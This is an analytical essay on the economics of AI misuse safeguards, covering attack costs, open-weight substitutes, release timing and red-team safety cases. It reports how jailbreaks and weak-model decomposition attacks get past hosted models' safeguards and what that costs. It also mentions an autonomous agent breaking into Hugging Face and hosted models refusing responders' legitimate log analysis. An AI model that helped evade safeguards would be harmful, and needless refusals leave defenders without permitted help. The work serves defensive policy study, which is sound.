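Suppose a retrained copy of the developer's model is worth *V* to an attacker, while a substitute is worth *W* and costs him *c₀* to obtain and alter. He retrains the protected model only if

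*V* − *c(s)* > *W* − *c₀*, or equivalently *c(s)* < *V* − *W* + *c₀*.

The right side of the second inequality is a cap on useful hardening. If *V* is $10,000 and the substitute gives the attacker 80% of that for $300, he can gain $7,700 from the substitute. Once *c(s)* passes $2,300, he switches to it, and further hardening has no effect on him. Without a substitute, he would keep attacking the protected model until *c(s)* reached $10,000.

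After switching, the attacker still does harm, but the safeguard has left him with a model that is 20% less capable. The table assumes that harm would be $1 million with the protected model and is proportional to a model's value to the attacker.

| Substitute's value, compared with the protected model | Attack cost at which he switches or gives up | Most harm that hardening can prevent |
|---|---|---|
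| No substitute | $10,000 | $1 million |
| 50% | $5,300 | $500,000 |
| 80% | $2,300 | $200,000 |
| 95% | $800 | $50,000 |
| 100% | $300 | 0 |

A better substitute makes it cheaper to drive the attacker away and less useful to do so.

The harm an attacker causes need not be proportional to the value he places on a model. If a fraudster values the substitute at 80% of the protected model only because it works more slowly, his victims may lose just as much, in which case the safeguard prevents no harm. The cap also differs between attackers. An attacker who values the protected model at $100,000 and the substitute at $80,000 keeps attacking the protected model until the cost reaches $20,300, so hardening it past $2,300 can still affect him.

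### How far open models trail closed ones

The obvious substitute for an attacker who wants a model he can alter freely is the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open models released since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release.

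The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed by four months on average since January. Its *Open-weight models* gives an October 2025 estimate of about three months. It also reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, which matters for attackers who can't rent or buy larger machines.

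The lag in hacking ability is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills and found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI put GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The lower figure is for narrow tasks and the higher one for long attacks on simulated networks.

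*W* depends on the attacker's task as well as the lag in months. If both models can write a convincing phishing email, the open one is a perfect substitute for that purpose, however far it trails on other tasks. But even a three-month lag may make the open model useless for an attack that only the newest closed model can complete.

The substitute may also have weaker safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build complete software exploits on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

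Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, so they have an interest in the comparison. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2. It found that the model's safeguards let it help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American reference models.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the risk to assess is marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what people could already do with existing technology. They found that research was too thin to establish its size for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

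1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against this added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the example with the 80% substitute, the existing risk is $800,000 and an unprotected release would add $200,000. A safeguard that raises the attack cost above $2,300 reduces this marginal risk to zero, even though the attacker still does $800,000 of harm. If banks or other defenders already stopped half of such attacks, both the existing and the marginal risk would be half as large.

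Using other developers' unprotected models as the baseline creates a problem when several developers do it. Suppose two developers have equally good models, there is no other substitute, and an attack does $1 million of harm. Fully protecting one model costs $200,000. Each developer correctly concludes that its own safeguard would prevent nothing, because the attacker could use the other model. Neither adds a safeguard, although protecting both models would cost $400,000 and prevent $1 million of harm.

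The baseline can also rise gradually. If each new release adds 5% to the harm that was possible before it, every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but after fifteen releases the possible harm will have more than doubled.

These objections apply to careless uses of marginal risk, not to the concept itself. Marginal risk correctly measures the effect of one decision when all others stay fixed. If an unprotected release leads a competitor to drop its own safeguards, the marginal risk of that release includes the resulting harm. Developers or a regulator can also assess a joint decision by comparing the harm when every developer protects its model with the harm when none does. The developer of the most capable model can't excuse an unprotected release by pointing to substitutes, because no equal one exists yet.

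Whether the two developers need a binding rule depends on how much of the harm each counts as its own loss. If each counts the full $1 million, protecting both models is a Nash equilibrium, because a developer that dropped out would save $200,000 but bring back $1 million of harm. Each then needs only a credible assurance that the other will protect its model too. A developer that bears little of the harm would break a non-binding agreement to save the $200,000.

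### Diverting the attack to someone else

Developers usually bear only part of the harm, and how much each bears may depend on whose model the attacker used. Suppose a developer must spend $20,000 on safeguards to raise the cost of attacking its model by $1,000. The attacker again values either model at $10,000 and chooses the one that is cheaper to attack. Each developer can then avoid blame by making its own model slightly more expensive to attack than the other's.

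The outcome may be too much protection or too little.

| | Harm falls on the developer | Harm falls mostly on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm from an attack | $300,000 | $1 million |
| Loss to the developer whose model he uses | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| What the developers spend | $200,000 each | At most $50,000 each |
| Does the attack happen? | No | Yes |
| Cheapest outcome overall | Spend nothing and accept the harm | Spend $200,000 each and prevent it |

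In the first case, the two developers keep outspending each other until an attack costs $10,000 and the attacker gives up. Neither can then cut its spending without becoming the target, so together they pay $400,000 to prevent $300,000 of harm. In the second case, no developer will spend more than the $50,000 it stands to lose, which raises the cost of an attack by at most $2,500. This spending may change which model the attacker uses, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

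The second case is closer to malicious fine-tuning, where outsiders suffer most of the harm. But a developer that worries mainly about its reputation may still overspend on measures that keep its own name out of the news.

*Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, by Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that defenders who share a goal can still protect targets less well if they plan separately. The coast guard and police forces patrolling the port of New York are an example of such defenders. In a simple case, one defender can guard target 1 or 2 and another can guard target 2 or 3. If they coordinate, they can guard each target two-thirds of the time. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both guard target 2, and the highest coverage they can guarantee for every target is 61.8%.

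The ratio between the best coordinated and the best uncoordinated result, in the worst possible game, is the price of miscoordination. For identical targets, Jiang and colleagues prove that

4/3 ≤ price of miscoordination ≤ *e*/(*e* − 1) ≈ 1.58.

The upper limit comes from comparing a target's total coverage when defenders never overlap with its coverage when they choose independently. If defender *i* guards the target with probability *cᵢ*, the first is Σ*cᵢ* and the second is 1 − Π(1 − *cᵢ*), which is always at least 63% of the first. When the targets differ in value, the price has no upper limit.

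Defenders can do much worse if they plan as though later defenders did not exist, even when the targets are identical. Suppose there are two groups of nine targets, and each of two defenders can guard either all of its own group or a single target in the other group. If each guarded its own group, every target would be guarded all the time. But the first defender, planning alone, spreads its effort evenly over its ten options and guards each target 10% of the time. The second does the same, so no target is guarded more than 20% of the time.

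AI developers mostly guard their own models, so these results apply best to work they could share, such as investigating a group of attackers who hold accounts with several hosted services. Developers who investigate separately may duplicate one another's work and leave other suspects unexamined.

### What a common minimum changes

A common minimum standard raises the cost of attacking the weakest model, which is the one an attacker would choose. In the example where the public bears most of the harm, a rule requiring both developers to make their models cost at least $10,000 to attack would prevent $1 million of harm and cost the developers $400,000 in total. Neither would comply voluntarily, since each would spend $200,000 to avoid a loss of at most $50,000.

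The rule works much less well if it omits a model. Suppose a third model, outside the standard, gives the attacker 80% of the value for $300. He then abandons the two covered models once attacking them costs $2,300, a level their developers can reach for $92,000 in total. A standard of $10,000 would still cost the developers $400,000 and prevent the same $200,000 of harm. Regulators should therefore check which substitutes a standard leaves out before deciding how strict to make it.

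The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the framework did not cover open models.

### What it costs to get past hosted models' safeguards

The nonprofit FAR.AI has measured how unevenly developers protect their models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models that were current in July 2026 for jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request that get past safeguards without changing the weights. The costs they measured are therefore not estimates of *c(s)* for retraining, but a hosted model that is cheap to jailbreak can substitute for one that is expensive to retrain.

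The researchers count a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. They assembled 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak:

1. He tries a candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed.
2. He tests each survivor on 103 requests in total, enough to be reasonably sure that it is universal.
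3. He stops at the first one that passes.

The expected cost is roughly

price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

For example, suppose a query costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first test and one in a hundred is universal. The attacker uses 17.5 queries per candidate on average and spends about $88, compared with $515 if he tested every candidate on all 103 requests. The correction raises the estimate if most successes are variants of one technique, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

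| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

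"Over $14,200" means that the search found no universal jailbreak. The researchers are 95% confident that, if one exists, finding it this way would cost at least that much. Outside biology, the costs differ between developers by a factor of at least 24, and in the chemical domain by a factor of more than 100. The biology result is less certain than it looks, because the automated grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a sample that people also checked.

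The dollar figures depend heavily on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 instead of $206 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain because it divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. The ranking of the models is much more stable than the prices. Skill also matters. When an expert chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. Neither search found a universal combination against the two strongest models. The tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate enough to help a criminal.

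If a hacker found Grok 4.5 as useful as a retrained open model, the open model's tamper resistance would be capped at $206. A hacker who feared detection might pay more to run the open model privately.

FAR.AI's researchers faced a similar choice when they needed models to rate the harmful requests for their test. Closed models often refused, so the researchers used open ones.

The proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, covers 67 attack techniques that other developers already counter with publicly described defences. It requires that no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques can reliably obtain usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Failing the standard shows that a developer has neglected protection its competitors already have, though a model that meets it may still be insecure. FAR.AI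 suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

Such a requirement could remove the cheapest hosted substitutes. It would have less effect on open-weight models, because several of the recommended defences, including filters on requests and answers, work only on hosted models.

### When a weak model helps an attacker use a strong one

A weaker open model may also complement a protected one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied an attacker who has an unrestricted weak model and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides a harmful task into questions that look innocent, the strong one answers them, and the weak one combines the answers. Brown and colleagues measure the resulting uplift on a set of tasks *T* as

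Δ(*T*) = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

where *r* is the share of the tasks that the attacker completes, either with both models or with the weak one alone.

They tested this on 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and well-protected models refused.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Combined with a weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
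| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The combination helped most against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. The weak model alone did little better than guessing, but the researchers had chosen the questions partly because it did badly on them, so the uplift on ordinary tasks would be smaller. They also counted an answer as correct when three strong models agreed on it, which is less reliable than having experts check it.

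An attacker can combine the two models instead of defeating the strong model's safeguards directly. Suppose full access to the strong model is worth $10,000 to him, the combination is worth $7,000 and costs $500, and the weak model alone is worth $2,000 and costs $300. He nets $6,500 from the combination and $1,700 from the weak model alone, so he prefers the combination once a direct attack costs more than $3,500. Hardening the strong model against direct attack beyond that point has no further effect on his choice.

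The developer has more control over this combination than over an ordinary substitute, because one of the two models runs on the developer's own service. If monitoring raised the cost of the combination to $5,500, the attacker would gain more from using the weak model alone, and hardening against direct attack would make a difference until a direct attack cost $8,300.

The developer has to monitor each customer over time, because the individual questions look harmless. Brown and colleagues found such tracking promising, though an attacker can try to evade it by switching accounts, which gives the developer another reason to check customers' identities.

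Attackers can also retrain a weaker open model on a stronger hosted model's answers. A developer that prevents bulk collection of its model's answers therefore makes other developers' models harder to misuse as well.

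## Delay, early access for defenders and open release

Withholding a model's weights only delays attackers, because someone else will eventually publish a comparable model. It also delays defenders who would have used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. A developer's choice of how and when to release a model is therefore also a safeguard, and its value depends on whom it delays and for how long.

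### Four release policies

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four policies for a finished model:

- Controlled access: the developer keeps the weights and offers the model as a hosted service or to approved users.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes immediately, with refusal training and other default safeguards.
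- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes immediately with few safeguards.

These policies affect sophisticated adversaries, opportunists and defenders. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can remove the safeguards from published weights, and they look for another model if the developer withholds the weights. Opportunists rarely have the means to do either. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of them short of money.

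Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Substitutes arrive at a constant rate of *λ_A* per year for adversaries and *λ_D* for defenders, so the average waits are 1/*λ_A* and 1/*λ_D* years. If a group has several routes to a substitute, such as theft, copying a hosted model's answers or a foreign release, its total rate is the sum of the rates for each route. Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

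The model adds up each policy's benefits and harms over time, discounted at a rate *ρ*, and subtracts a one-time loss for releasing weights that nobody can take back. The yearly harms already include ordinary misuse, so the one-time loss covers only the extra harm from the release being permanent.

### Who waits longer

Access that starts today and never ends is worth 1/*ρ* discounted years. A group that has to wait *T* years for a substitute gets *e*^(−*ρT*)/*ρ* instead. Averaged over the random wait, this comes to

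*λ* / [*ρ* × (*λ* + *ρ*)].

The expression rises with *λ*, so restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when *λ_A* > *λ_D*. With Commey's rates and a *ρ* of 0.35, unrestricted access amounts to 2.86 discounted years. Restriction reduces this to 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so defenders lose more.

Release after *t* years gives a group something new only if the group has not already found a substitute, which has probability *e*^(−*λt*). After one year, this probability is 39% for adversaries, 50% for defenders and close to 100% for opportunists, who have no other route. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, adversaries are more likely to gain from the release. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, for example, the probabilities after one year are 82% and 22%.

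Neither result means release is the better policy. An adversary may be able to do far more with the same model than a defender can, and opportunists often gain the most from release.

### The threshold for open release

In the simplest version of the model, harm is proportional to capability. Let *X* be the yearly harm that sophisticated adversaries do once they have the capability. Let *Y* be the present value of the other effects of open release, which is the gain to defenders and other users minus both the harm from opportunistic misuse and the loss from the release being permanent.

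Control postpones the harm *X* until the adversaries find a substitute, and this delay is worth *X*/(*λ_A* + *ρ*). Open release is therefore better when

*Y* > *X*/(*λ_A* + *ρ*), or, if *Y* is positive, *λ_A* > *X*/*Y* − *ρ*.

This is a rearrangement of Commey's threshold. In the table, which uses invented figures, *X* is $1 million a year and *ρ* is 0.25.

| Everything else, *Y* | Threshold for *λ_A* | Better policy |
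|---|---|---|
| −$0.5 million | None | Control, however fast substitutes arrive |
| $0.5 million | 1.75 | Release if the average wait is under 7 months |
| $1 million | 0.75 | Release if it is under 16 months |
| $2 million | 0.25 | Release if it is under 4 years |
| $5 million | None | Release, however slowly they arrive |

The first row shows that the developer should keep control if the harm opportunists would do exceeds the benefits of release, even if hostile states already have something just as good. People often argue for publishing on the grounds that such states do. Withholding the model would then no longer delay them, as with the ready-made substitutes of the previous section, but it would still keep the model from opportunists, who don't have an equivalent.

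### What permanence costs

In this game, the developer commits to a policy once and learns nothing afterwards. A real developer keeps learning about its AI model, but it can change its decision only before it publishes the weights.

Suppose a release is equally likely to benefit society by $6 million or cost it $4 million. Releasing now is worth $1 million on average. If a year of hosted use would reveal which outcome to expect, the developer could wait and release only in the good case. Waiting is worth $3 million on average, or about $2.3 million after a year's discounting at 25%. Releasing immediately therefore gives up about $1.3 million, even though its expected value is positive. A developer using Commey's model would have to include this sum in the one-time loss.

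Waiting has no such advantage if the developer would learn little during the year. The argument is stronger for a delay with a specific purpose, such as finishing an adversarial fine-tuning test, than for an indefinite one. Commey suggests that developers should state in advance what would make them reconsider a release decision, such as new foreign weights or a sharp fall in running costs.

### Safeguards that experts can remove

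In Commey's model, a default safeguard that sophisticated adversaries can remove may still be worth having, because it stops some opportunists. Let *M* be the yearly harm they would do without it and *δ* the share of this harm that it deters. Let *P* be the yearly protection that defenders get from the model, *f* the share of this they lose because the model refuses legitimate requests, and *b* the yearly loss to other users. If the loss from permanence is the same either way, the safeguard is worth having when

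*δM* > *fP* + *b*.

Suppose that without a safeguard, opportunists would do $1 million of harm and defenders would get $2 million of protection. The safeguard costs defenders 10% of that protection, or $200,000, and costs other users $100,000. It is worth this $300,000 total if it deters 60% of the opportunists, which prevents $600,000 of harm, but not if it deters only 25%, which prevents $250,000.

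Shared copies without refusals are likely to lower *δ* after release, but defenders can use them too, so *f* falls as well.

Refusals can badly hurt defenders who are responding to an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Commey, the company's response team asked commercial hosted models to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team did the work with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The incident shows that controlled access can hinder defenders even when they have an account, though one incident can't establish how large *f* usually is.

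### The early-access formula

A defender-first window helps only if the selected defenders turn the model into working protection in time. Suppose they finish at a random moment, at a rate of *μ* per year, and the developer publishes after *τ* years. They have a real head start if they finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before publication. The probability of this is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ_A*) × [1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ_A*)*τ*)].

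The first factor is the defenders' chance of winning the race if it had no deadline. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the deadline.

With a deployment rate of 0.5, an adversary rate of 4 and a window of one year, the first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989, so the defenders are protected first with a probability of about 0.11. An unlimited window would raise this only to 1/9. The next table also uses an adversary rate of 4 per year, which means an average wait of three months.

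| Defenders' average deployment time | 3-month window | 1-year window | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7.5% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 months | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 month | 74% | 75% | 75% |

When substitutes arrive this quickly, a longer window helps little compared with deploying patches faster, so a developer could gain more by paying engineers to write and test patches than by postponing publication for another six months.

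For hacking, there is some evidence about both rates. AISI treats the four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that this lag has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

A six-month lag corresponds to a *λ_A* of 2. Landolt and colleagues use a figure of about 63 days for the average time software companies take to fix a known flaw, which corresponds to a *μ* of 5.8. With a one-year window, the formula gives defenders a 74% chance of being protected first. If the substitute always arrived after exactly six months, instead of at a random time with that average, their chance would be 94%.

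Both figures are probably too high, because 63 days is the time to fix flaws that companies already know about, and defenders with a new model first have to find the flaws. The lag between release dates is also a poor measure of how long any particular adversary must wait. A state might steal the weights long before a rival publishes similar ones, while a small group might lack the hardware to run the rival's model. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for the earlier Kimi K3.

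### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Commey also compared all four policies in a simulation where harm rises disproportionately as adversaries' lead over defenders grows. The simulation used one set of baseline values, then 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs spread over chosen ranges. The last two columns show how often each policy performed best.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Best in main ranges | Best in wider ranges |
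|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Every input is an illustrative assumption, so these shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. They also change greatly with the input ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The best window at the baseline is 1.72 years, but the simulation allowed no window longer than two years, so this isn't a recommendation.

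The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. The share of cases in which control is best falls from 25.3% in the quarter of cases with the slowest adversary substitution to 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. It rises from 2.5% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. A developer that studies only how soon rival states will catch up may therefore neglect the more important question of how many new attackers its release would create.

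Commey also tested what happens when defenders and adversaries both need time to put published weights to use. At the baseline values, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders are ready sooner than sophisticated adversaries. Tamper-resistant training could in principle give defenders this lead by slowing the adversaries down, but a retraining run that takes hours or days adds almost nothing to their delay.

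### A race between patches and exploits

Landolt and colleagues model the head start in more detail. In their game, a laboratory decides how many weeks a defender has a new model before the attacker gets it. A head start of zero is a public release, and under an embargo neither side gets the model. The two sides then race over up to three software flaws.

Each week, each side attempts one step, and the model it uses determines its chance of success. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a patch the defender shipped. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. About 11% of affected systems then install the patch each week.

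A step that succeeds with probability *κ* takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. For a single flaw, and ignoring the route through a shipped patch, the researchers' estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview imply these average times:

| Who has the newer model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
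| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the newer model speeds up both, but it also widens the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. The patch comes first only when the defender alone has the newer model. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the capability gap between the two sides matters much more than their shared level of capability.

The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent (from 0.27 to 0.34) and the defender's welfare barely changed (from −13.79 to −13.22). When the defender had Mythos Preview but the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. Once the game includes the laboratory's own cost of delay, the best delay for the laboratory is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one.

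The success rates came from a panel of five experts simulated with GPT-5.1, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each read the same benchmark results and estimated the weekly chance of completing each step. The researchers then drew 150 sets of rates for each of four successive model upgrades, based on how much the panel disagreed. Early access for the defender was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws.

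That range probably understates the uncertainty, since one model played five roles and its mistakes are likely to recur across them. The length of the window is even less certain. No public data exist on what a delay costs a laboratory, so the researchers picked a value for which the best window is neither zero nor the whole period. They say that the game identifies a strategy but not a precise duration. They also assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can.

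### Where the two models disagree

The models differ most in how attackers get the capability. Landolt and colleagues' attacker has to wait for the laboratory to release its model, so a larger jump in capability justifies a longer window. Commey's adversaries may find a substitute at any time, and the faster they can find one, the less valuable a window that exists only to provide a head start. Open models currently take about 24 weeks to catch up in hacking, so a competitor's release might end a laboratory's recommended 24-week window early.

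The models also differ on whether the weights should ever become public. Commey recommends permanent control if opportunistic misuse is severe and substitutes are slow to arrive. The game in Landolt and colleagues has no opportunists and no separate loss from release being irreversible, so publishing after the early-access window does little harm. Its single defender always gets early access, whereas Commey's window reaches fewer than half as many defenders as open release does. That limited reach is a reason to publish earlier when many small organisations need the AI model.

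The defender's speed is decisive in both models. In Landolt and colleagues' sensitivity test, the rates of writing and testing patches had the most influence on the results, and *μ* has a similar role in Commey's formula. *μ* differs from the repair rate in Majumdar and Chavan's model, which applies after an attack has succeeded. The case for an early-access window is therefore weakest for harms that can't be patched quickly. A few months of early access could let a browser maker fix hundreds of flaws, but it would do much less to protect a population against a new pathogen.

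### What happened in a real window

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported.

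The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably in Mosk's comparison with other large non-Chinese firms, so the lower share does not show that the head start prevented attacks. Some of the unexploited flaws might have led to attacks later, so it may be too early to see the benefit.

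Defenders may also have been finding flaws faster than the flaws could be fixed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches, which they must do to be protected.

The comparison has weaknesses, since Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. When compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the rise in disclosures was only about 40% and less certain statistically. Firms without access may have benefited indirectly. After the launch, independent researchers who had specialised in the 13 firms' software reported fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software.

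### Commercial reasons to open or close

A developer won't necessarily choose the release date that is best for the public. Controlled access protects the developer's subscription income even if it doesn't delay any attackers, and open release can undercut a competitor while outsiders suffer the harm from misuse.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies these incentives in a game with a generalist, who owns a general model, and a specialist, who fine-tunes it for a legitimate market. A regulator first sets an openness threshold, *θ*, between 0 and 1, and a penalty for models below it. The firms then bargain over how to share revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. The generalist earns a share of the revenue from a closed model but mainly reputation from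 an open one.

A generalist with a weak model may open it partly, because it needs specialists to make the product worth buying. One with a strong model can sell it as it is and prefers to keep it closed. To change its mind, the penalty has to be at least

*θ* × [(*δ* − *ε* − *c*) × *α₁* + *α₀*],

where *α₀* and *α₁* are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work, *δ* is now the generalist's share of revenue, *ε* is the value of reputation and *c* is the cost of running the model. Suppose *θ* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.6, *ε* is 0.15, *c* is 0.01 and the specialist adds almost nothing. The necessary penalty is then 0.72 for a model with a performance of 1, and 3.6 for one with a performance of 5.

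The game has no malicious fine-tuners, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. Their result is relevant here because some laws reward openness, such as the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. Developers of weaker models are the most likely to publish in response to such a rule, whether or not they have good safeguards.

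*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) similarly finds that a firm with a larger lead over open rivals has more reason to stay closed. The leading developer therefore tends to withhold its model while followers publish theirs, and the followers' commercial decisions largely determine *λ_A*. As the followers catch up, withholding the model brings the leader less commercial benefit and gives defenders less extra time.

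## Estimating how much misuse the next safeguard prevents

Whichever form of release a developer chooses, it must decide whether another safeguard is worth adding. That depends on the marginal prevented misuse, which is the harm the extra safeguard is expected to prevent. A developer can estimate this in six steps.

### A procedure

1. Measure the attack cost. Pay red teams to attack the model on different budgets, such as $200, $2,000 and $20,000, and record which ones reach the harmful capability. Repeat the test with the proposed safeguard in place.
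2. Estimate how many people would try to misuse the model and how much each could spend.
3. Price the substitutes. Find out what the best alternative would cost these attackers and how much harm they could do with it.
4. Estimate the harm that one successful attacker would do.
5. Calculate the expected harm with and without the safeguard, then subtract the safeguard's cost, including what legitimate users lose.
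6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs and report the range of results.

The first step takes a lot of testing, because a few failed attacks prove little. If ten equally skilled teams all fail with a budget of $2,000 each, the developer can be 95% confident only that such a team succeeds less than 26% of the time. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 failures in a row, which would cost $118,000 in attack budgets alone.

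For the third step, a developer can run the same tests on its own retrained model and on the substitutes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. After malicious fine-tuning, the model scored about the same as Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 on questions about laboratory protocols. An attacker interested in biology would therefore have lost little by using one of those models instead.

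### A worked safety case for a hosted assistant

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn red-team results into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical hosted assistant and attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

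It starts with the red team:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Each red-team member tries to get the requests answered. Graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).
3. The developer plots how many requests each member has fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
4. It adds time for account bans. The main team keeps working after a violation but takes a time penalty, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
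5. It combines the members' curves into one estimate of *E*(*r*), the extra time an attacker needs to get *r* requests answered.

The results mean little unless the red team tries hard. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for evading safeguards, drop the weakest performers, and exclude anyone with shares in the developer. Members of the public could also earn bounties. The red team could use anything a real attacker could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

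The next stage is the uplift model, which converts time into harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after *t* days. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*.

The developer calculates *R* with no assistant, with an unprotected one and with a protected one. Only *p*(*t*) changes between the three cases. Experts estimate it for the first two, and the red team's results supply the third. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, then

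*p*(protected) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unprotected) at time *r*/*Q*.

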